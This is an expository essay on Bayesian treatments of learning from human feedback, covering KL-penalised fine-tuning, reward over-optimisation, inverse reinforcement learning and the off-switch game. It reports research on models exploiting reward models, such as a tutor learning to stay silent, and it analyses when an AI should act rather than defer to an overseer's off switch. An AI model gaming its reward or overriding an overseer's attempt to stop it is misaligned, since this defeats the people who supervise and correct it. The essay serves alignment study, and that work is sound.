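In one case study, Kallioinen and colleagues predict body fat from 13 measurements that are easier to take, such as height and wrist circumference. The model used the same prior for every measurement's effect, and the estimates looked reasonable, but the check showed a conflict for the wrist. Wrists vary much less in size than abdomens, so a prior that was loose for the abdomen was tight for the wrist and pulled its estimated effect towards zero. When they scaled each prior to its measurement, the wrist estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the conflict disappeared.

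They advise against adjusting priors just to make the check's warnings stop. Changing the wrist prior was reasonable because nobody had meant it to be informative. If it had expressed real knowledge, the conflict might have been a reason to doubt the data. The check can also miss an answer's dependence on the prior, because scaling has no effect on a flat prior. A learner that starts at odds of 1 to 1 would pass, since 1 raised to any power is 1, even though starting at 20 to 1 would lower its answer from 97% to 60% at c = 0.7.

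Another way to test for conflict is to calculate how probable data like these were under the prior and the likelihood together. At c = 0.7, with prior odds of 4 to 1 for B, the probability of seven or more votes for A is about 14%, so the vote is only mildly surprising. With prior odds of 20 to 1, the probability is 4%. Repeated surprises of this sort would be evidence of an error in the learner's model, but the error could be in the prior or in the assumptions about the overseer.

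### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

Developers who fine-tune a language model with a KL penalty are making the same calculation, usually without describing it that way. For a given prompt, let π0(x) be the probability that the starting model gives response x, and r(x) the score that the reward model gives it. The developers want the probabilities π(x) that maximise

Σ π(x) r(x) − λ Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π0(x))

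The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, μ, for the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(x) to zero gives

r(x) − λ (log(π(x)/π0(x)) + 1) − μ = 0

and therefore

π(x) = π0(x) × exp(r(x)/λ) × exp(−1 − μ/λ)

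The last factor is the same for every response, so

π(x) ∝ π0(x) × exp(r(x)/λ)

The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) identifies the starting model π0 as the prior, exp(r(x)/λ) as the evidence and the fine-tuned model as the posterior. λ is a temperature that divides the reward, so 1/λ has the same role as η in a tempered likelihood. A very large λ leaves the model almost unchanged. As λ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because the model would lose all its variety.

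For two responses, the formula takes the familiar form:

odds after training = odds before training × exp((r₁ − r₂)/λ)

If the reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, exp(r₁ − r₂) is the odds that an annotator prefers the first response. Fine-tuning therefore gives the reward gap the weight of one annotator's judgement at λ = 1, and of five independent judgements that all agree at λ = 0.2.

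The analogy with ordinary updating is incomplete because the formula doesn't include the amount of data. A reward model trained on 500 comparisons moves the language model as far as one trained on 500,000 if both give the same scores. Only the choice of λ can account for the amount of data.

### A bad response with an inflated score

Suppose the starting model gives a bad response 1% of the time and a good one 99% of the time. The reward model would score the two equally, except that it overstates the bad response's reward by 2. At λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the bad response, initially 1 to 99, by e² ≈ 7.4. At λ = 0.2, it multiplies them by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000.

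| λ | Odds of bad to good, starting from 1 to 99 | Starting from 1 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 to 1 | 0.0007 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 to 1 | 0.005 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 220 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

In the middle column, the bad response's share rises from 7% at λ = 1 to 50% at about λ = 0.44 and more than 99% at λ = 0.2. A starting model that gave the bad response one-hundredth as often would be safe at λ = 0.5 but not at λ = 0.2.

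With the same numbers, the model can also trust the signal too little. If the rare response really is better by 2, a λ of 1 leaves its probability at only 7%, so the model mostly goes on giving the worse answer. The formula gives the same result whether the score is accurate or inflated. Like β, λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### Experiments on over-optimisation

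*Over-optimisation* occurs when training a model towards higher scores makes it worse by the standard that the scores are meant to represent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and a language model was then trained on the smaller models' scores. The gold score first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted

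gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found that the same curve also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a reward model.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whichever λ they used. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to other training settings. If it holds, the number of training steps also controls how much the system trusts the reward. A developer who drops the penalty still keeps some of the prior, because training begins at the starting model and stops before fully optimizing the reward.

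Later experiments have also found that the penalty gives limited protection. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the scores of a fine-tuned judge, using values of λ from 0 to 0.1. In every case, the model learned to score well with that judge while a stronger gold judge rated it poorly. But these values of λ were small, because the training method rescales the scores in each group of responses to a standard deviation of 1. If the formula applied exactly, even λ = 0.1 would multiply a response's odds by about 22,000 for each standard deviation of advantage. Training therefore relied heavily on the judge even at the strongest penalty tested, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen at λ = 1.

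Many developers now leave the penalty out, at least where a fixed rule checks the answers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples, and warn that leaving it out is riskier with a learned reward model or an AI judge. They also studied a compromise called a *reference reset*, which replaces the starting model in the penalty with the current one from time to time. Under the formula, a reset counts the same reward again as if it were new evidence. If each round of training reached its optimum, k rounds would have the same result as one round at λ/k. Resets still improved the results in their summarisation experiments. They attribute this to training settling in regions where the reward changes slowly and is more accurate, an effect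 the formula doesn't cover.

If the starting model serves as a prior, replacing it with a worse prior should do harm. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, roughly tested this by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. Apart from an adjustment for length, this is equivalent to using a flat prior over all responses, or to raising π0 to the power 0. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate where training with the KL penalty remained stable, every model with the flat prior soon over-optimised. Lower learning rates helped the smallest and largest models but not the middle one, which ended up no better than its starting point. They ran each setting only once, so the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

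Staying close to the starting model also preserves its errors. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Both answers earn the same reward, so exp(r/λ) cancels from their odds. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the wrong answer's share of accepted answers is therefore the same as in the starting model, about 13%, for any λ. Actual training can depart from this optimum. When each wrong answer was acceptable for only one problem, training without the penalty nearly eliminated the wrong answers, and accuracy reached 97.8%. With λ = 0.3, their share returned to its starting value and accuracy fell to 82.1%.

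### How λ should change with the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a model should move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. They proved that, in a simplified setting, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. K should therefore grow in step with log M. A smaller K wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one adds no real gain and risks over-optimisation.

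The logarithm arises because exceptional responses are hard to find. If response quality follows a bell curve, the best of m responses is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons can rank only a limited number of responses. Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000, using labels from a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the peak gain followed this pattern closely. It still followed the pattern, though less closely, when random errors changed a third of the labels. However, they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train one by reinforcement learning.

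The result can be converted into a rule for λ. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the formula for π gives a divergence of σ²/(2λ²). Setting this equal to log M gives

λ = σ/√(2 log M)

This is about 0.28σ for 600 comparisons and 0.20σ for 300,000, so five hundred times as much data justifies lowering λ by only about 30%. The slow rate of change is more useful than the exact values, which depend on simplifying assumptions, such as how far comparisons on one prompt inform the reward on another.

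### Discounting only the doubtful rewards

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* makes the more basic criticism that a model kept near its starting point by the KL penalty is still maximising the wrong reward, only within a smaller range. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* similarly argues that the penalty controls how far the model moves but discourages every departure equally, even where the reward is accurate. In its experiments, a larger λ kept the model close to its starting point but limited what it could discover.

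The alternative is to discount each reward according to how uncertain it is. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF (2026)* treats the reward of a response as a probability distribution and replaces it with a cautious value:

cautious reward = −b log E[exp(−r/b)]

E is the average over the distribution, and a smaller b means more caution. For a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the cautious reward is m − s²/(2b). Suppose the reward model in the earlier example has no uncertainty about the good response but has a standard deviation of 2 for the bad one, perhaps because its training data included few similar responses. At b = 1, the cautious reward of the bad response is 2 − 4/2 = 0. The bad response loses its advantage, so its odds stay at 1 to 99 even at λ = 0.2.

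A reward model's uncertainty estimates help only if they are high where the model is wrong. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, in *Bayesian reward models for LLM alignment*, found that uncertainty estimates from a Bayesian reward model reduced over-optimisation when used to pick the best of several responses. But in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a method that penalised disagreement among three reward models had a win rate of about 6% on a summarisation task, against 60% for a method that suppressed unreliable updates. Reward models trained on the same labels can make the same mistake without disagreeing. Ackermann and colleagues penalise steep gradients instead of estimating uncertainty, on the theory that a sharp peak in the reward is often an error. They got better results than with a KL penalty, but their theory doesn't rule out errors that are broad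 and flat.

### Whether a pretrained model is a reasonable prior

A pretrained language model is trained to predict text, so its probabilities, when used as a prior, reflect how common a response is, which is a poor guide to whether people want it. The model gives common misconceptions high probability and may give an unusually good answer very little. Developers often reduce this problem by first training the model on examples of good responses, as Gao and colleagues did. This makes the prior a better guide to what people want, although the examples also come from fallible people.

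In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem remains even if the model learned only from people whose conduct everyone trusts. Predictive training makes a model give reasonable probability to what those people do. It does much less to make the model give very low probability to things they would never do, and a KL penalty relies on those low probabilities.

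The proof concerns an idealised predictor that assigns prior weight to every computable account of how the trusted people behave, with more weight on shorter accounts. Each account has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. The variant takes only slightly more code, so its prior weight is only slightly lower. Past data can't count against it, because both accounts have made identical predictions so far. The predictor must therefore give reward-maximising behaviour some real probability in new situations, and reinforcement learning can raise that probability with only a small increase in KL divergence. More data barely helps, since simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

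Cohen and colleagues also trained Mixtral, an open language model, to act as a teacher, rewarding it when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. They capped the total KL divergence over a conversation at 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) in some runs and 20 in others. With the 20-nat cap, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and was a safe source of reward. With the 10-nat cap, it moved partway towards silence. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

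A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the starting model gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, so the trained model was probably further from human teachers than from the model that imitated them. The experiment shows that a limit which looks strict can allow a large change in behaviour, but it leaves parts of the theory unconfirmed, in particular the claim that the highest-scoring behaviour tends to be simple.

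The results of Çağatan and Akgün indicate that a flat prior is still not preferable. Cohen and colleagues instead propose a more cautious prior, which gives each action the *lowest* probability assigned by any plausible account of how the trusted people act. If the true account is among these, a learner that stays close to this prior is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people themselves. Where the accounts disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the learner uses the remainder to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues could not test this prior because nobody yet knows how to compute it for a large language model.

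## Overestimating the overseer when inferring goals

People reveal many of their goals through what they do, without ever stating them. A learner that watches someone steer a robot, or choose a route for it, has to work out which reward function would explain those choices. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner needs a set of candidate reward functions, a prior over them and a likelihood, usually the exponential choice formula, written here with its sum in full:

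P(choice | r, β) = exp(β × r(choice)) / Σ exp(β × r(option))

Here r is a candidate reward function, and the sum covers every option the person had.

Suppose a delivery robot is considering two explanations for its owner's choices between pairs of routes. Either the owner wants speed, which is the truth, or the owner likes routes near the park. In five comparisons, the owner picks the faster route four times and the slower one once, by mistake. If the owner wants speed, each faster choice gains 1 in reward and the mistake loses 1. All five chosen routes also happen to pass slightly closer to the park than the alternatives, which gains 0.1 each time if the owner likes routes near the park.

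| Assumed β | Likelihood if the owner wants speed | Likelihood if the owner likes the park | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 1.1 to 1 for speed |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.040 | 1.9 to 1 for speed |
| 5 | 0.0065 | 0.093 | 14 to 1 for the park |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.21 | 4,600 to 1 for the park |

Someone who picks the better option four times in five at this margin has a β of about 1.4. A learner that assumes a β near that value favours the true goal, but only slightly after so few choices. If it assumes β = 0.1, it stays close to even odds, and if it assumes β = 10, it becomes almost certain of the wrong goal. At β = 10, someone who wanted speed would almost never make the one slip, while someone with a slight preference for the park could plausibly have made all five choices. A learner that assumes a high β therefore favours a reward that weakly explains every choice over one that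 explains most of them well.

### Three propositions about β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, advise designers who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side. They support this with three propositions:

1. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward maximises the likelihood at any β.
2. The learner becomes more confident as β rises.
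3. If the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β rises.

The third explains the bottom rows of the table. If the chosen option is worse than the best one by s, its likelihood under the true reward is at most exp(−βs). Ghosal and colleagues prove this by dropping every term in the sum except the best option's. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a safeguard from earlier work, which is to assume that the person follows the formula 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. With two options, every choice then has a likelihood of at least 5%. In the route example, this would cut the odds for the park at β = 10 from 4,600:1 to about 4:1.

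The proof of the first proposition has a gap because it treats the likelihood as depending only on the reward of the chosen option, when the sum over all options also changes with the reward function. Suppose the true rewards of two options are 0.8 and 0.6, and a rival reward function gives them 1 and 0. A flawless person picks the first option. At β = 1, the likelihood of that choice is 0.55 under the true reward and 0.73 under the rival, so the true reward doesn't maximise it.

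A weaker version does hold if all candidate rewards have the same scale and the comparisons vary evenly across everything the rewards depend on. Every candidate then produces the same spread of gaps between options, and candidates differ only in which choices they get wrong. The true reward gets none wrong, so with enough choices it has the highest likelihood at any positive β.

Ghosal and colleagues establish the second proposition only at β = 0, where the learner keeps its prior, and in the limit of infinite β. The learner's confidence need not rise steadily in between. In the example with the rival reward, a learner with even prior odds gives the rival a probability of 57% at β = 1, but this returns to 50% in the limit because both candidates rank the chosen option first. A higher β still usually makes a learner more confident, since it rules out candidates that rank another option above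 the chosen one.

Even in its corrected form, the first proposition doesn't show that a low β is harmless. It identifies the reward with the highest likelihood, which necessarily has the highest posterior probability only if the prior is uniform. Suppose the robot's designers had set the prior odds at 4 to 1 for the park, and the owner's pattern of choices repeated ten times. After those 50 choices, the odds would be about 180 to 1 for speed at β = 1, but would still slightly favour the park at β = 0.1. A uniform prior hides this drawback of distrust because even the faintest evidence for the true reward is then enough to put it ahead.

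### Simulated people

Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of β in a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where a reward function gives each of four colours a value. Simulated people gave feedback by steering an agent through the grid (a demonstration), comparing two paths, or choosing when to stop the agent. One learner assumed β = 1, another knew the real β, and a third estimated β in a calibration phase. There, the person gave feedback on rewards supplied by the experimenters, and the learner chose the β that made this feedback most probable. Four known rewards with five pieces of feedback each were enough to estimate β closely. Each learner then inferred an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback.

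The main measure was *regret*, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that an agent loses by acting on the inferred reward. When people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, fixing β at 1 led to far higher regret than fitting it, and fitting it did about as well as using the true value. When people were more consistent than β = 1 implies, fixing it at 1 did little harm.

Part of this asymmetry may come from using regret as the measure. Underestimating β increased the error in the colours' inferred values but not the regret. Ghosal and colleagues explain this by noting that adding a constant to every reward can leave behaviour unchanged. Shrinkage is at least as likely a cause. At a low β, the posterior stays spread over many reward functions, and averaging them pulls the values towards zero. An agent that only maximises the inferred reward behaves the same whether the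 values are 1 and 0.5 or 0.1 and 0.05. The difference would matter to an agent that had to weigh that reward against something else, such as the burden of asking another question.

### Which biases a fitted β can absorb

Real people also make systematic errors, which no value of β describes exactly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three of these errors. Myopic people undervalued later rewards, people with an "extremal" bias focused mainly on the most intense moments, and optimistic or pessimistic people misjudged how likely good outcomes were. Fitting β to demonstrations reduced regret under the first two biases but not under optimism. When people were both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 at β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with the correct model of the biases (standard errors were about 0.1).

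β can stand in for myopia because the value that fits a myopic person stays about the same from one reward function to another. A learner can measure it on known rewards and apply it to an unknown one. For optimism, the best-fitting β varied more with the reward, so the calibration transferred poorly. Under extreme optimism or pessimism, no combination of reward and β came close to the person's behaviour.

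A model can also fit people's behaviour well and still be poor for inferring their goals. The formula described extremely myopic people well, but it did so almost equally well with any reward function, so the learner couldn't tell which was true. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring goals. In their example of nine observations, one model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that the other does, but it assigns the true goals a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other.

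Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that assuming β = 10 for people with various biases damaged inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one of their examples, a myopic person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The learner concludes that the two rewards are similar in size. Some of this damage may come from the high β, since Ghosal and colleagues found that lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 improved inference from myopic demonstrations, while raising it to 5 made inference worse.

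### Seven people and a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues repeated the test with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the grid at six steps a second and having the agent keep sliding if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour. The learner fitted β on four rewards and then tried to infer the fifth, for a total of 35 trials.

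Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The improvement was clearest when the learner chose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These p-values are probably too small, because the tests appear to ignore the dependence between trials by the same person. The study compared a fitted β only with β = 1, so it supports measuring β but didn't test whether a deliberately low value is safer.

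The advice to underestimate the overseer is weakest when the learner chooses its own questions. Someone giving a demonstration chooses among a huge number of paths, and a noisy person will probably choose an uninformative one. A comparison can restrict the choice to two paths that separate the candidate rewards. Demonstrations are therefore more informative than comparisons when β is high and less informative when it is low. In one simulation, people were very noisy in demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very consistent in comparisons (β = 10). A learner that assumed the same default β for all feedback underestimated how reliable the comparisons were and asked for the wrong feedback. Using the correct β to choose questions mattered more there than using it to interpret the answers.

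### When the scale of the reward is free

All of these simulations fixed the scale of the reward by requiring the squares of the four colour values to add up to 1. Without such a rule, behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game is then indistinguishable from a highly irrational one in a high-stakes game. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) removes the ambiguity by making the reward weights add up to 1. Calibration on known rewards also fixes the scale, and *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) proves that a single known gap between rewards is enough in principle.

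A wrong β doesn't harm the ranking of options if the reward scale is free and there is plenty of data. If the learner assumes five times the real β, it infers reward gaps a fifth of their real size. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, extend this to behaviour over many steps. With unlimited data, a learner with any wrong β still ranks all possible ways of behaving correctly, as long as the person otherwise follows the formula.

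The scale does matter if the developer then fine-tunes a model with a fixed KL coefficient λ. In that case, overestimating β, which means treating annotators as more consistent than they are, makes the model follow them less, the reverse of its usual effect. Suppose the real gap between two responses is 1 and the real β is 1, so annotators prefer the better response 73% of the time. A reward model fitted with β = 5 matches that 73% with a gap of only 0.2. With λ = 0.2, fine-tuning then multiplies the odds of the better response by e ≈ 2.7, instead of e⁵ ≈ 148 for a gap of 1.

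A uniformly low β also does not correct systematic errors. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on simulated labels for questions that tend to trigger cognitive biases. Three in four labels favoured the biased answer. The model's accuracy on test questions fell from 42.4% before this training to about 1.7% afterwards, whether the reward model used a β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. The training method rescaled scores within each group of responses, which would remove any difference in scale that a uniform β had made.

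Horter and colleagues got 67.6% when they set β separately for each label, lowering it where another language model judged the chosen answer to be biased. This worked only for biases the judge could recognise. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 types of bias on which the judge was right over 85% of the time, and by at most 1 point for the four on which it was close to chance.

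If β varies between questions, a learner that assumes a constant β can get the ranking wrong even when the majority answers each question correctly. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. People easily notice the difference between B and C but pay little attention to the other differences, so they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. A learner that fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these preferences gives B a large reward because of the lopsided vote against C, and it would still rank B above A if it collected more votes of the same kind.

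Xing also looked for signs of this in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes comparing pairs of language models. The part of the voting pattern that no single ranking score could fit was slightly larger than chance would explain. Varying attention could have caused this, but so could pooling votes from different people and prompts.

### Options the person never had

The choice formula also assumes something about the person's competence, because its sum covers the options that the learner *thinks* the person had. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The controls are so awkward that the person's best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. The robot has to decide whether the person wants the cup upright or the coffee spilled.

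Suppose the reward is minus the fraction spilled under the first goal and plus the fraction spilled under the second, and the learner assumes β = 5. The same attempt then leads to three different conclusions, depending on the options in the sum:

| Amounts that the learner thinks the person could have spilled | Odds after seeing 75% spilled |
|---|---|
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 12 to 1 for spilling |
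| 75% or 100% (the truth) | 3.5 to 1 for keeping the cup upright |
| 75% only | 1 to 1 |

In the top row, the learner assumes the person has skills they lack, so it infers that anyone who wanted the cup upright would have spilled less. A lower β weakens the wrong conclusion but doesn't reverse it. At β = 1, the odds still favour spilling as the goal by 1.6 to 1, and they grow with every further demonstration.

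Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this difference is general when the person always picks the best available option. A learner that overestimates the person's options may become certain of the wrong reward, because it rules out the true reward when the person fails to choose a better option that they never had. A learner that underestimates the person's options never rules out the true reward, though at worst it assumes that the person had only one option and learns nothing.

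Jonnavittula and Losey built a learner on this principle. It compares each demonstration only with variations that the person could probably have produced, such as noisier versions or ones that need fewer joystick commands. Ten students taught a robot arm three tasks. The new method inferred their goals more accurately than a standard one that assumed they could demonstrate anything, and the students preferred it. But the researchers had made all three tasks impossible to demonstrate properly, so they tested only situations in which overestimation was the danger. With a skilled user, the same learner could miss information. In the coffee example, if it considered only spills of 75% and 100%, it couldn't distinguish someone who wanted the cup upright from someone who deliberately poured out three quarters.

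### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

A learner can also overestimate how much a person is trying to tell it. Milli and Dragan call people *literal* if they simply pursue their goal and *pedagogic* if they choose actions that will inform the learner. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal person walks on the grass half the time and on the pavement half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it's allowed.

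The robot sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, the probability that grass is allowed falls from 50% to 33%. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, the probability falls to zero, since a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one will therefore be certain that grass is forbidden in half of the cases where it is allowed. A robot that makes the opposite mistake puts the probability at 33% when it could have been certain that grass is forbidden.

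Milli and Dragan prove that the first mistake is never the better one to make, whatever the task. Let H₀ and H₁ be a literal and a pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ robots that respond optimally to each, and U the payoff that person and robot share. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to its own type of person. The middle step assumes that someone who tries to teach a literal robot does at least as well with it as someone who doesn't. So a literal robot does at least as well when it overlooks a person's teaching as when the person is literal, and in both cases it does at least as well as a robot that wrongly expects a literal person to teach.

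They tested this on data from 60 people who had moved through small grids, half of them instructed to teach. As predicted, the literal robot inferred rewards more accurately from the literal group. It was also slightly more accurate with the people trying to teach, though not significantly so. One reason may be that the pedagogic model described only 70% of those people better than the literal model did. In simulations, however, that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy by only about ten percentage points, which would have left it ahead. The people must have departed from the model in other ways that reduced its accuracy more.

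### How much damage a small modelling error can do

Any model of human behaviour will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can. For any data set of continuous actions, such as steering angles, and any model of the person, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

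The construction relies on narrow spikes in probability density. The density at an exact steering angle can be enormous even though the spike around it contains almost no probability. Hong and colleagues give their imaginary person a spike at exactly the actions in the data set, and only for certain true rewards. Those actions are then the person's most likely ones, but the learner's model has no spikes, so the learner attributes the actions to a different reward. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the spikes have to match the data and a real person would also take similar actions.

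They also prove a reassuring result under a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Plotted against the reward parameters, the log-likelihood of any action must form a single hill that curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. If this holds for both the real person and the model, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the average covers the situations that the person actually encounters. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so better models of people bring better guarantees. How useful the guarantee is depends on c. With a divergence of 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.02 if c = 1, but the bound is 20 if c = 0.001. For reward vectors of length 1, whose squared distance can't exceed 4, a bound of 20 guarantees nothing.

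The Bradley-Terry formula can have a very small c. If the gap between two options is θd, where θ is the unknown reward parameter and d is known, the curvature is β²d²p(1 − p), with p the probability of the choice. The curvature approaches zero when the choice is nearly certain or when β is very low. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) said that log-concavity is probably not true of human behaviour, "but almost".

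Hong and colleagues found no sudden failures in simulations of people who were myopic or misunderstood the physics of a task. They also recorded ten people landing a simulated spacecraft and trained a model to imitate them. As they moved the learner's assumptions from near-perfect play towards this model, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. That is encouraging, but researchers who don't already know the right assumptions can't move straight towards them, as this experiment did.

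Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data rarely provide, and leave open whether strong log-concavity normally holds. In their own analysis, the choice formula tolerates any error in β but none in the *discount factor*, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later. If that factor is 0.99, adding 0.99Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each step's reward doesn't change behaviour, for any function Φ, because the additions cancel along the way. If the learner assumes 0.98, they no longer cancel, and they leave a remainder of 0.01Φ per step, which can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be. Small errors about how actions change the environment cause the same problem. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that assuming a flawless person is worse still, because that model tolerates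 no misspecification of any kind.

These worst cases allow every possible reward function. A learner that considers only simple rewards, such as one value for each of four colours, may exclude the damaging ones. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions could help, but only if the true reward is still among the candidates.

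## Ignoring correct guidance: when distrust costs more

The advice to underestimate β suits a learner that only draws conclusions. If it distrusts the overseer, it stays close to its prior until more evidence arrives. But a learner that can also act relies on its own judgement whenever it discounts the overseer's, so it may carry on when the overseer rightly tries to stop it.

### The off-switch game

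*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, so both receive the same payoff.

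Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. If the person judges the action correctly with probability c, deferring is worth

0.8 × c × 1 − 0.2 × (1 − c) × 2 = 1.2c − 0.4

The first term comes from good actions that the person allows, and the second from bad ones that the person fails to stop. Deferring beats acting if c is above 2/3. A wrong estimate of c does harm only if it puts the learner on the wrong side of that threshold:

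| Real c | Assumed c | Decision | Payoff | Best possible | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Act | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Defer | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Both estimates are off by 0.3, but the learner loses three and a half times as much by trusting too little as by trusting too much. A learner whose estimate falls on the wrong side of 2/3 loses 1.2 times the distance between the overseer's real accuracy and 2/3, and 0.9 is further from 2/3 than 0.6 is.

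The threshold depends on how confident the learner is in the action. Let G be the expected gain, 0.8 × 1 in the example, and L the expected loss, 0.2 × 2. Deferring is the best of the three options if

c > max(G, L) / (G + L)

| Probability that the action is good | Accuracy the person needs |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 98% |

In the bottom row, ignoring even a flawless person loses only 0.02, while deferring to someone with an accuracy of 0.9 loses 0.08. Over-trust is now the worse mistake, as long as the learner's confidence is justified. If the real probability is still 0.8 and the learner only believes it is 0.99, ignoring the person with an accuracy of 0.9 loses 0.28, as before.

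### What makes deferring worthwhile

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, waiting for that person's decision is at least as good for the learner as acting immediately or switching itself off, whatever the learner believes. Waiting is strictly better if the learner thinks the action could be good or bad, because free, reliable information can't make a decision worse on average. A learner that is certain of the action's worth gains nothing from asking, and it will avoid asking anyone who might err. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

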